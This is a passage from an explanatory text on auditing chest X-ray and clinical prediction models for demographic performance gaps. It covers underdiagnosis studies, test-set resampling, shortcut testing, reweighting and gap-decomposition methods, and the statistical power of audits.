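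The researchers trained a DenseNet-121, a standard 121-layer image network, on each collection and on all three combined. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They used one threshold for all patients and chose it to maximise the F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value).

A positive result for "no finding" means the model labels the patient healthy, so the usual meanings of the error terms are reversed. The false positive rate is a miss rate, the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labels healthy. A false negative is a false alarm, a healthy patient whom the model labels as diseased.

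In MIMIC-CXR, miss rates were higher in women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. The other two collections had no data on race or insurance in this study. In CheXpert, rates were highest in women and people aged 20 to 40, although the difference between the sexes was slight, according to the supplement to an earlier version of the study, *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*.

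The pattern was different in the NIH collection, where miss rates were highest in men and people over 80. Few of its patients were that old, and the hospital admits only people with illnesses that its researchers are studying.

The groups with more misses generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random mistakes would raise both error rates, so this pattern is "consistent only with selective algorithmic underdiagnosis". The pattern rules out random mistakes as the whole explanation, but a perfectly calibrated model can also produce it when one group is healthier, as group A was in the three-level example. Young patients are usually healthier than old ones, so the pattern is weak evidence of bias against them.

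Among patients the model labeled "no finding", younger people and women were less likely to be ill than older people and men. The researchers attribute this to differences in prevalence, but they still want equal miss rates because a sick patient the model overlooks is at a disadvantage whatever the cause.

### The objections and the reply

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argue that the experiment could not identify the cause of the gaps. The groups differed in age and in disease, and doctors may also have overlooked disease more often in some of them. In CheXpert, the share of images labelled "no finding" depended heavily on age:

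| | White women | Asian women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

With differences this large, a single threshold should produce unequal error rates even if the model has no fault. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest that developers could correct for differences in age and prevalence by resampling the data, reweighting the training examples or adjusting the thresholds. If doctors had mislabelled one group's X-rays, relabelling them might be the only remedy.

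Their other main objection is that the test labels had the same faults as the training labels, because the researchers had split each collection at random. A model that reproduced doctors' oversights would match the test labels and might show no gap, while a model that detected the overlooked disease would appear to make mistakes. If the test labels were accurate enough to reveal underdiagnosis, the training labels must have been accurate too, and could not have caused the model to underdiagnose.

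This objection shows that the absence of a gap would prove little, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the gaps the study found. A model that detected overlooked disease would seem to raise more false alarms in the underserved group, because more patients there would have disease while their records list them as healthy. However, the study mostly found fewer false alarms in such groups.

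Mislabelling could also have caused the observed pattern. Jones and Glocker's experiment with random mislabelling suggests that a model that can identify the affected group from the image may predict "no finding" more often for that group. It would then miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms in the group, even when scored against the faulty labels.

The title of a second letter, by Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), makes a similar point: *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. The original authors replied to both letters. According to the short news report *Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022), they agreed with several points about prevalence, training on biased data and the labelling software, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before anyone uses such models in the clinic.

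### How test-set resampling works

Resampling changes the test data and leaves the model alone. The auditor first chooses a target mix of patients, such as equal numbers from each race with the same ages and the same share of each diagnosis. The next step is to sort the test images into cells by race, age and label. Each image then gets a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{target share of the cell}}{\text{actual share of the cell}}.$$

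The auditor draws images at random according to these weights, putting each one back after drawing it, then recalculates the error rates on the new set. Images from underrepresented cells may appear several times, and others may not appear at all.

Suppose a model misses disease in 30% of younger patients and 15% of older ones, whatever their race.

| | Group A: with disease | Group A: missed | Group B: with disease | Group B: missed |
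|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 200 | 60 | 600 | 180 |
| Older | 800 | 120 | 400 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 1,000 | 240 |

The miss rate is 18% in group A and 24% in group B. If the auditor resamples so that half of the patients with disease in each group are young, each young patient in group A appears 2.5 times on average and each older one 0.625 times. The miss rate is then 22.5% in both groups.

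Changing prevalence alone would not have this effect, because the miss rate depends on the mix of sick patients, not their number. Balancing prevalence affects the miss rate only if it also changes that mix, for instance the patients' ages or which diseases they have.

### What balancing changed

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, joined by Stefan Winzeck, applied this method to CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker et al., 2023). They again trained DenseNet-121 models and set each threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% across all patients. In CheXpert, Black patients were on average eight years younger than White patients and five years younger than Asian patients.

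The resampled test sets had equal numbers from each race and controlled for age differences and disease prevalence. The table converts the published "no finding" results into miss rates and false alarm rates.

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert misses, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert misses, balanced | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| CheXpert false alarms, original | 21% | 20% | 16% |
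| CheXpert false alarms, balanced | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| MIMIC-CXR misses, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR misses, balanced | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| MIMIC-CXR false alarms, original | 25% | 26% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR false alarms, balanced | 26% | 27% | 23% |

The gap in miss rates between Black and White patients fell from 3 percentage points to zero in CheXpert and from 6 points to 1 in MIMIC-CXR. The AUROC for "no finding" had already been similar across races, so the models ranked patients about equally well within each race. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the CheXpert gap may have come mainly from differences between the groups in the test set rather than from a biased model.

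The mix of diseases may explain part of the change. Pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, appeared in 37% of Black patients' CheXpert test images with a finding, compared with 44% of White patients' (calculated from the published counts). In MIMIC-CXR, the figures were 26% and 38%. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found that effusion was underrepresented among the patients their models missed, so it is probably easier to recognise as disease than many other conditions. A group with fewer effusions would then have a higher miss rate even if the model treated everyone alike.

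The balanced results are less certain than they look. The CheXpert test set had only 312 "no finding" images from Black patients. In the original data, the model correctly called 84% of them healthy, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 88%. After resampling, the figure was 81%, and the published interval shrank to 80% to 82%. But resampling copies images without adding information, and an ordinary calculation for 312 images gives an interval of roughly 77% to 85%. The miss rate estimate used more images, but the data are still compatible with a remaining gap of about two points in CheXpert.

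Balancing the test set by race also revealed a difference between the sexes. The false alarm rate in CheXpert was 21% for both women and men, but in the balanced set it was 22% for women and 18% for men.

### The gap that remained for pleural effusion

Balancing changed the gap for pleural effusion much less. Here the model predicts a disease, so sensitivity and false positive rate have their usual meanings.

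| | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, Black | False positive rate, White | False positive rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, original | 77% | 71% | 21% | 16% |
| CheXpert, balanced | 78% | 72% | 21% | 18% |
| MIMIC-CXR, original | 84% | 79% | 22% | 15% |
| MIMIC-CXR, balanced | 85% | 80% | 22% | 16% |

In both collections, the models still found a smaller share of effusions in Black patients after balancing. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at detecting the condition in these patients. The CheXpert results support this, because the balanced AUROC was 0.85 in Black patients and 0.87 in White patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC was slightly higher in Black patients (0.90 compared with 0.89). That model seems to rank Black patients as accurately as White patients but give them lower scores. A lower threshold for Black patients could therefore find more of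 their effusions but also cause more false alarms.

The labels record whether an effusion is present but not how large it is. If Black patients had smaller effusions, balancing on age and prevalence would not remove the difference.

### Running each model on the other collection

To find out whether the gaps came from the training data, Glocker and colleagues tested each model on the other collection. In the training data, 9% of CheXpert images and 31% of MIMIC-CXR images were labelled "no finding", so a gap caused by that data might change when a model trained on the other collection is tested on the same images.

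The gap in missed disease between Black and White patients largely persisted. On CheXpert images, both models missed disease in 23% of Black patients and 20% of White patients. On MIMIC-CXR images, the figures were 25% and 19%. Sensitivity for effusion also remained lower in Black patients. Glocker and colleagues take this as a sign that the composition of the test sets causes the gaps.

The experiment makes a fault in only one training set an unlikely explanation, but it cannot rule out a fault that both sets share. Both come from American academic hospitals, and the same labelling software processed their reports. If doctors at both hospitals overlooked the same kinds of disease in Black patients, models trained on either set could have learned the same bias.

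### How balancing can hide underdiagnosis

Balancing on recorded prevalence treats the labels as correct. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 patients, A and B, have exactly the same diseases, but doctors miss half of the effusions in group B and record those patients as "no finding".

| | Group A: patients | Group A: missed by model | Group B: patients | Group B: missed by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
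| Effusion, recorded | 400 | 40 | 200 | 20 |
| Effusion, overlooked by doctors | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Other disease, recorded | 400 | 120 | 400 | 120 |
| Healthy | 200 | – | 200 | – |

The model has learned from these records to treat small effusions in group B as normal, so it misses all 200 that the doctors overlooked. An audit counts those 200 answers as correct. The measured miss rate is 20% in group A (160 of 800) and 23% in group B (140 of 600), but the true rate in group B is 42.5% (340 of 800).

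Suppose an auditor then resamples group B to match group A's recorded diagnoses. Each recorded effusion in group B counts twice, and the measured miss rate falls to 20%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to zero, just as it did in CheXpert, although the model really misses more than twice as much disease in group B. The audit would give the same results if the 200 overlooked patients were healthy and the model were right about them.

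Whether balancing hides underdiagnosis depends on which diseases doctors overlook. If they overlooked all kinds of disease haphazardly in Black patients, and the model learned to predict "no finding" more often for those patients, its miss rate for them would rise at every age and for every disease, and balancing would not remove the gap. The CheXpert result is therefore evidence against a large effect of this kind, but it is little evidence either way about underdiagnosis concentrated in particular diseases.

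Errors by the labelling software are a separate problem. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a comparison with radiologists in which CheXpert's "no finding" labels had an F1 score of only 0.76. If sensitivity and positive predictive value were equal, the software would wrongly record a finding for about a quarter of healthy patients.

Such errors can create a gap even if they are equally common in every group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B are healthy, and the software wrongly records a finding for a quarter of the healthy patients in each group. A model calls 80% of healthy patients and 20% of sick patients healthy in both groups. In group A, 925 patients have a recorded finding, and the model calls 200 of them healthy, or 21.6%. In group B, it calls 200 of 850 healthy, or 23.5%. Group B's rate is higher because it includes more healthy patients whom the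 model classified correctly but the software mislabelled. Resampling by label would not remove this gap, because it would copy the mislabelled patients along with the rest.

The software may also work less well in some groups. EMJ's *Study Finds Age-Related Bias in NLP Tools for Chest X-ray Annotation* describes a test of four labelling tools, including CheXpert's. Their accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 94.3%, but all four performed poorly in patients over 80. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* reports that one of the two test sets had 692 MIMIC images balanced by age, sex and race, and three radiologists supplied the reference labels. Glocker and colleagues balanced their data by age, among other variables, but uneven label quality could still distort their comparison between age groups.

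Radiologists could check more directly by re-reading a random sample of "no finding" images from each group, without knowing the patient's race or the original report. If they found overlooked disease more often in Black patients, a gap of zero on the balanced test set would no longer be reassuring.

### Recognising race and using it

Balancing the test set also does not show how a model reaches its answers. Imaging models can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists generally cannot. A model might therefore rely on an association between race and disease in the training data instead of signs of disease in the image.

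Researchers often look for demographic information by freezing a trained disease model and teaching a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. When Glocker and colleagues did this with their CheXpert model, the new layer recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. The method worked just as well with a network trained only on ordinary photographs, and even a network with random weights reached 0.67. A disease model's features can therefore contain information about race that its own final layer doesn't use.

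Glocker and colleagues also trained a model to predict disease, sex and race together. The main directions in which its features varied with race and sex were largely separate from the main direction for disease, but scores for effusion were still distributed differently in Black patients. They found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak effects.

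### Shortcut testing

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of demographic information in a model and checked whether its error gaps changed. They gave a model for pleural effusion a second output that predicted age, then trained 125 versions, strengthening the age signal in some and suppressing it in others. They tested every version on the same patients, so differences in prevalence or age within the test set cannot explain why one model had larger gaps than another.

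With the NIH images, models that encoded more age information had somewhat larger performance gaps between age groups (a rank correlation of 0.22). Patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. When the researchers removed training images to widen this difference to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they made the two groups similar in age, the correlation was no longer significant.

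Encoding a patient's age was not enough to cause a performance gap between age groups. Among models that encoded age about equally well, the average performance difference per decade of age was 1.6% for those trained on the age-balanced data and 47% for those trained on the biased data.

The researchers define a shortcut as a use of age or race that affects fairness without considerably improving performance. By that definition, the result for effusion in the original data is ambiguous, because suppressing age improved fairness slightly but made the model less accurate. Older people may really have more effusions, in which case some use of age is legitimate.

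The evidence for race is stronger. In a CheXpert model for cardiomegaly, more encoding of race correlated with larger gaps in error rates (0.47), and some models had smaller gaps with no loss of accuracy. These results are not adjusted for age or prevalence, so they do not show how much of the original gap between Black and White patients came from the shortcut.

The method can also provide evidence that a model is not using a shortcut. A skin model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients and strongly encoded age, but changing how much age information it encoded had no significant effect on the sensitivity gap. The gap may instead exist because acne looks different in older patients or is rare among them in the training data.

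### Larger studies of demographic shortcuts

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, using several methods to reduce unfairness. Models that encoded more demographic information generally had larger error gaps. For "no finding", the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for combinations of sex and race. Gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

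These correlations come from the unbalanced test data. In a separate analysis, the researchers followed Glocker and colleagues by balancing the test set on age, race and disease prevalence. Some gaps shrank, including the one between races for "no finding", but significant gaps remained for other combinations of disease and patient group. This is good evidence that recorded age and prevalence do not explain all of the gaps. Severity, image quality and faulty labels could still contribute to those that remain.

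The correlations alone do not prove that the models were using harmful shortcuts. Several training methods reduced the error gaps with little loss in AUROC, but models with smaller gaps for "no finding" tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. This trade-off is expected when groups differ in risk, so some of the demographic information may have helped the models estimate risk correctly.

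Results from other hospitals give more reason to suspect shortcuts. Choosing the model with the least demographic information before testing on images from those hospitals led to smaller gaps there than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. If the models had relied only on stable differences in disease, removing demographic information would have been less likely to help.

The 2025 vision-language study by Yang and colleagues compared radiologists with CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports without separate disease labels. In the whole MIMIC collection, the model's miss rate for "no finding" was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. Groups with more misses again tended to have fewer false alarms. The researchers did not balance these data by age or prevalence, so the result is open to the same objections as the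 2021 study.

They did balance a set of 480 images by age, sex and race, but used it to test how well the model and radiologists could recognise those characteristics. The model's features identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while radiologists did only slightly better than chance. Glocker and colleagues had obtained the same figure in CheXpert from a network trained on ordinary photographs, so an AUROC of 0.78 is weak evidence that CheXzero uses race to diagnose disease.

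The study's comparison with radiologists is less open to these objections, because the model and the radiologists read the same images. But the researchers set the model's threshold to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity, while the radiologists used their own judgement. Error gaps can change with the threshold, so a fairer test would compare the model and the radiologists at the same overall sensitivity.

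## Reweighting and decomposing a gap

Resampling the chest X-ray test sets made the groups alike by copying some images and dropping others. Weighting does the same without random draws by letting each patient count as more or less than one person. It also works for a variable with many values, such as predicted risk. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses weighting to test whether a chosen variable accounts for a group's error rate.

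### Weighting the population to resemble one group

The auditor first chooses a control variable $V$, such as age or predicted risk, which involves the moral judgement about mediators as well as a statistical one. The next step is to estimate each person's chance of belonging to group $a$ given $V$. That chance becomes the person's weight:

$$w_i = P(A=a \mid V_i).$$

People whose $V$ is typical of group $a$ get a high weight, whichever group they belong to. The weighted population therefore has the same distribution of $V$ as group $a$. The auditor calculates the model's performance in this weighted population and subtracts it from the group's own:

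$$T_a = \text{average of } m \text{ in group } a - \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the score for one prediction. For sensitivity, $m_i$ is 1 for a flagged patient and 0 for an unflagged one, and both averages include only patients with the condition.

If $T_a$ is zero, the model performs as well in group $a$ as it would in the whole population reweighted to have that group's distribution of $V$. The difference in $V$ is then enough to explain the group's error rate. If $T_a$ is clearly not zero, people with the same $V$ must differ between groups in their predictions, their outcomes or both. A zero is weaker evidence that they don't differ, because the model can do better than expected in the group at some values of $V$ and worse at others.

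### Reweighting the three-level example

An auditor can also turn one group directly into another. To make group A resemble group B, each person in A gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{P(A=b \mid V_i)}{P(A=a \mid V_i)}.$$

In the three-level example, where a calibrated score gives everyone a risk of 2%, 10% or 40%, $V$ is the predicted risk. Group B has half as many people at 2% as group A, so each person at 2% in group A gets a weight of one half.

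| Predicted risk | A: people | Weight | A: people after weighting | A: cases after weighting | B: people | B: cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (not flagged) | 800 | 0.5 | 400 | 8 | 400 | 8 |
| 10% (flagged) | 150 | 2.33 | 350 | 35 | 350 | 35 |
| 40% (flagged) | 50 | 5 | 250 | 100 | 250 | 100 |

Weighting raises group A's sensitivity from 69% to 94% and its false positive rate from 17% to 54%. Both now equal group B's.

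The cost is precision. Fifty people now stand for 250, and if a few of them were unusual, the result could change a lot. A common approximation, from the statistician Leslie Kish, gives the number of equally weighted people who would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{2{,}267} \approx 441.$$

Group A's 1,000 people therefore provide about as much information as 441 unweighted people. Its 51 cases, the only people used to estimate sensitivity, provide about as much as 35. The formula is only a rough guide, because the actual loss of precision depends on which patients the model gets wrong. In this example, all the missed cases have low weights, so the estimate is more precise than 35 cases would suggest.

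Now suppose the score is too low for some people in group B, and 6% of those with a predicted risk of 2% have the disease. The model misses 24 cases instead of 8, and sensitivity in group B falls to 135/159, or 85%. Group A's reweighted sensitivity is still 94%, so the adjusted gap is about 9 points. Adjusting for predicted risk therefore does not hide this failure.

The crude comparison would hide it. Sensitivity is 85% in group B and 69% in group A, so an auditor who didn't adjust the figures would conclude that the model serves group B better.

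The size of the discrepancy depends on the comparison group. Pfohl and colleagues' statistic compares group B with a population that includes group B, so the extra missed cases lower sensitivity in both. In the weighted population, sensitivity is 91%, and $T_B$ is −6 points instead of −9. If group B made up 90% of the population, $T_B$ would be close to zero even with the same failure. The statistic is therefore better suited to finding problems in minority groups than in a group that makes up most of the data.

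### Which variable accounts for a gap

Predicted risk worked as the control variable in the example because the score was right for everyone. In general, the right variable depends on how the groups differ and what information the model has. Pfohl and colleagues analyze several causal structures, using $X$ for the covariates (the model's inputs, such as age and test results), $Y$ for the true state and $R$ for the predicted risk.

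Under covariate shift, the groups have different covariates, but people with the same covariates have the same risk. Under label shift, the disease is more common in one group, but it looks the same in both. Under outcome shift, people with the same covariates have different risks in different groups, and under presentation shift, the disease looks different in each group. The table lists the control variables that are sure to remove the gap. An optimal model is one that predicts the true risk given its inputs.

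| How the groups differ | Model without group as an input | Optimal model with group as an input |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $X$, or $R$ if the model is optimal | $X$ or $R$ |
| Label shift | $Y$ | $R$ |
| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a mixture | None of the three | $R$ |

Without controls, no structure in the table guarantees equal performance, even for an optimal model. The last column generalises the three-level example, where only the spread of risk differed between the groups.

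Adding group membership as an input to a model can create a gap in sensitivity while improving predictions for everyone. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, a single test result averages 1 in ill people and −1 in healthy people, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Half of one group is ill, compared with a tenth of the other. The rates below follow from these settings for optimal models with a threshold of 50%.

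| Prevalence 50% / prevalence 10% | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without group | 72% / 72% | 92% / 92% | 82% / 90% |
| Model with group | 84% / 46% | 84% / 98% | 84% / 93% |

The first model satisfies equalized odds because it treats the same test result the same way in both groups. The second model needs stronger evidence to flag someone from the healthier group, as Bayes' rule requires. It is more accurate in both groups, but an audit would find a 38-point gap in sensitivity. Controlling for predicted risk would remove that gap, but controlling for the true state would not.

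An auditor can also use the table in reverse to test assumptions. If a gap remains after controlling for $X$ in a model that doesn't use group as an input, people with the same covariates probably have different risks in different groups. Developers could then look for missing inputs or consider using group membership. If a gap in sensitivity remains after controlling for $Y$, prevalence alone cannot explain it.

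### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues tested these predictions in seven simulated settings. They trained decision-tree models on 50,000 simulated people and tested them on another 20,000. In models without group as an input, controlling for covariates removed the gaps only under covariate shift or when the groups barely overlapped. Controlling for the true state removed the gaps only in those models, and only under label shift.

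Adding group membership to the model generally improved its predictions when people with the same covariates had different risks. It did not reliably improve both sensitivity and specificity, because a rise in one often came with a fall in the other. It did improve net benefit, which weighs the two kinds of error against each other. A developer who looked only at sensitivity might have rejected the new model despite its higher net benefit.

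The study's only real data are US census records from California. One set of models used about 950,000 records to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000, and another used about 730,000 to predict whether a person had public health insurance.

Adding race and ethnicity improved insurance predictions for nearly every group, and covariates generally did not explain the performance gaps. For income, the improvement was smaller and covariates explained more of the gaps. This may be because people of different races with the same recorded characteristics differ more in their insurance than in their income. Nobody knows the true causal structure of these records, so the results show that the method can distinguish between the two tasks, but not that it explains either correctly. The study also has no clinical example, and clinical labels are usually less reliable than a census answer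 about income.

### Selection bias and poorly fitted models

Controlled evaluation can fail when the patients in the data differ from those the hospital will use the model on. Pfohl and colleagues find that the consequences depend on what determines who enters the data. If entry depends only on covariates or group membership, a model that is optimal for each group in the data remains optimal in the whole population. If entry depends only on the true state, predictions will be too high or too low, but patients with the same prediction will still have the same risk regardless of group. If entry depends on the true state together with covariates or group membership, neither property is guaranteed.

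In one simulation, healthy people in both groups have an 80% chance of entering the data. Ill people have a 50% chance in the first group and a 25% chance in the second, as might happen if more of the second group's ill people never reached a hospital. Among people with a true risk of 20% who enter the data, 13.5% of the first group and 7.2% of the second are ill. An optimal model trained on the data will predict these figures.

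An auditor using the same data would find both predictions perfectly calibrated and, after controlling for predicted risk, would get a $T_a$ of zero. But at a threshold of 10%, the model would flag people from the first group and miss equally ill people from the second. The auditor could detect the problem only with outside information about who is missing.

Controlling for patient characteristics can also hide a model's poor fit. Suppose a model misses half of all heart attacks in smokers because its developers had little data on smokers, and group B has more smokers. The gap between groups disappears after controlling for smoking, since the model is equally bad for smokers in both. Yet better training could fix those misses, and group B would benefit most. The adjusted gap would look the same if heart attacks in smokers were unavoidably harder to detect.

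Controlling for predicted risk has the same weakness, because it would not reveal the missing blood test in the earlier example. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using controlled evaluation alongside ordinary results for each group. Comparing the model with a better one, trained on more data or with more inputs, would also show how many errors were avoidable.

### Covariate shift and outcome shift

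Related methods divide a gap into parts. Economists have long split pay gaps between groups into a part due to differences in characteristics, such as education, and a part due to differences in pay for people with the same characteristics. For a prediction model, the covariate part is the change in performance when only the mix of patients changes, and the outcome part is the change when patients with the same covariates have different outcomes.

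In the altered three-level example, group B has extra disease among people at low predicted risk. Changing group A's mix of risks to B's raises sensitivity from 69% to 94%, a covariate part of +26 points. Changing the disease rates then lowers it to 85%, an outcome part of −9 points. The crude gap of 16 points is the sum of these two opposite effects.

The choice of performance measure can change the conclusion. The model gets 18% of all predictions wrong in group A and 49% in group B. The covariate part accounts for 29 points of this 31-point gap and the outcome part for fewer than 2, because the 16 extra missed cases are few compared with the hundreds of false alarms. An auditor who decomposed accuracy would probably ignore the failure in group B.

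Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, add an intermediate step for patients who are common in one dataset and rare in the other. They compare outcomes only in a shared population, whose density at each value of $X$ is

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities in the two datasets. A type of patient missing from either dataset gets no weight. In practice, the auditor trains a classifier to tell the datasets apart and gives the most weight to patients from each dataset whom the classifier finds easy to mistake for patients from the other.

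Using predicted risk in place of $X$, the steps for the altered example are as follows.

| Population | Sensitivity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 69% | |
| Shared mix of risks, A's disease rates | 84% | +15 points |
| Shared mix of risks, B's disease rates | 63% | −21 points |
| Group B | 85% | +22 points |

The outcome part is now −21 points instead of −9, although the model and the patients have not changed. The shared population has a higher proportion of low-risk people than group B, and the extra disease is among those low-risk people. The parts of a decomposition therefore have no single correct size, and an auditor should report which mix of patients the outcome comparison used.

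The three parts suggest different remedies. If the model does badly on patients who appear in both datasets but are more common in the new one, reweighting the training data may help. If it does badly on patients who were rare in its training data, developers probably need new data. If the outcome part is large, the model may be missing an input, hospitals may record the data differently, or there may be a real difference in risk.

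Cai and colleagues tested this on census records and satellite images but not on clinical data. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which differs between the states, and the method attributed much of the drop to outcome shift. A new model trained in West Virginia with education included was right 70% of the time in Maryland. This shows how a missing covariate can look like a change in outcomes, although the researchers knew in advance which covariate was missing.

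### A drop in accuracy among heart failure patients

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, also estimate which covariates matter. They first separate the effects of changes in demographics, diagnoses and outcomes. For diagnoses and outcomes, they then estimate how much each variable explains of the variation in performance changes. They average this over many combinations of variables, since a variable's contribution depends on which others the analysis includes.

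They applied the method to a model that predicts readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital. The model used four demographic variables and 16 diagnosis codes from a large American safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance. The model was 70% accurate in the general patient population it was trained on and 53% accurate in patients with heart failure.

The drop came mainly from covariate shift. Simply comparing averages did little to identify the cause, because nearly every variable differed significantly between the two patient groups. The decomposition pointed to two diagnoses: conditions caused by drugs or toxins, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, since more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

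The result gives developers a starting point, but it does not show that the model was flawed. Even a perfect risk model is right only about half the time among people whose risk is close to 50%, and a decomposition of accuracy counts those unavoidable errors as covariate shift too. If heart failure patients had risks closer to 50% than other patients, accuracy would fall even with perfect predictions. Checking calibration among heart failure patients would help to distinguish this effect from a flaw in the model.

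### Searching for the patients who lose most

An average can hide a large failure in a small group, as with the low-risk people in group B. The SHIFT method, which Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, searches for such groups when a model moves to a new setting. The auditor chooses in advance the minimum group size and the smallest drop in performance that would matter.

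The first stage tests whether any large enough group has an unacceptable drop because of covariate shift or outcome shift. To avoid testing every possible group, the method uses one part of the data to find the most likely candidate and the rest to test it. If the test finds a problem, a second stage looks for one or a few variables that could explain it.

Singh and colleagues applied this to a readmission model that moved from an academic hospital (7,468 patients) to a safety-net hospital (6,515 patients). Average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but it fell by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the safety-net hospital's patients. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both kinds of shift. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they corrected the difference, the covariate test no longer showed a significant drop.

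This is more useful than a percentage split because it led to an error that someone could fix. It also shows why outcome shift should not be read as a biological difference. If one hospital counts visits that the other leaves out, a record of three visits will correspond to different risks at the two hospitals.

A non-significant result has opposite meanings in the two stages. In the first, it means that the method has not found a harmful shift. The second stage tests whether a variable fails to explain the drop, so a non-significant result puts the variable on the list of possible explanations. With little data, the first stage will miss harmful shifts, and the second will list variables unrelated to the drop.

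Simulations suggest the first risk is substantial. With 8,000 people from each setting, SHIFT detected a harmful outcome shift in a subgroup 56% of the time, compared with 26% for the better of two standard tests. For a harmful covariate shift, the rates were 94% and 46%.

The two studies also explained a similar problem differently. Both examined models that predicted public health insurance in Nebraska and did worse in Louisiana. Feng and colleagues found that annual income contributed most to the outcome shift, while Singh and colleagues found that demographics could explain the drop. The findings may differ because Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as background variables and did not rank them against income. The explanation an audit finds can depend on which variables the auditor allows as candidates.

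### When groups barely overlap

All these methods need comparable patients in both groups. If group A in the three-level example had only five people at 40% risk, each would need a weight of 50 to match group B. If it had none, no weight could make the groups alike.

Pfohl and colleagues' population weights are probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so they avoid extreme values. But when nobody in group A has a risk of 40%, everyone at that level in the weighted population comes from group B. Group B is then compared with itself at that level, which cannot reveal a problem. If the groups had no values of $V$ in common, $T_a$ would be zero for every group, whatever the model's faults.

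This could easily happen with X-rays that reveal a patient's age, sex or race to a model, because controlling for everything in the image would leave few comparable patients. In Pfohl and colleagues' simulation of barely overlapping groups, covariates explain the gaps, as they do under covariate shift. That agreement comes largely from the arithmetic and is not evidence that people with similar images have similar risks.

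Cai and colleagues' shared population avoids both problems by leaving out patients who have no counterpart in the other group. This makes the comparison fairer, but it covers fewer people. If group A had nobody at 40% risk, the shared population would exclude 250 people in group B, including 100 of the 159 cases in the altered example. An audit could then produce a precise estimate that applied to only about a third of the patients with the disease.

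An auditor should therefore publish what share of each group, and what share of its cases, has comparable patients in the other group. The largest weight and the effective sample size are also easy to report. Using fewer control variables can improve overlap, but it leaves more differences between the groups unadjusted.

### When an audit is too small to find a gap

A large gap in a small group may not be statistically significant. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on synthetic records for 16 diseases, into which they had built known disparities. They point out that an audit can find nothing for at least three reasons: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group is too small.

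They calculate the smallest gap in sensitivity that an audit would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level:

$$\text{minimum detectable gap} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of people with the disease in the smallest group and $p$ is a typical rate, which they set at 30%. With nine cases the minimum is about 60 percentage points, and with 100 it is 18. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 1,300 cases in each group, which means 26,000 people per group if 5% have the disease. After reweighting, $n$ should be the effective number of cases.

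The average gap between age groups in the synthetic data was 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 cases, so the minimum detectable gap was 33 points. An auditor would therefore have had little evidence for reporting "no age disparity".

Across 15 patient characteristics, how often a gap was significant correlated more strongly with the gap divided by its minimum detectable size (rank correlation 0.78) than with the size of the gap alone (0.56). That minimum is not a strict limit, since the gap by disability was significant for all 16 diseases at 9.5 points, well below its stated minimum of 17. One likely reason is that the audit tested the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rates, and false positive rates are usually calculated from many more people. The tests also combined three simulated cohorts.

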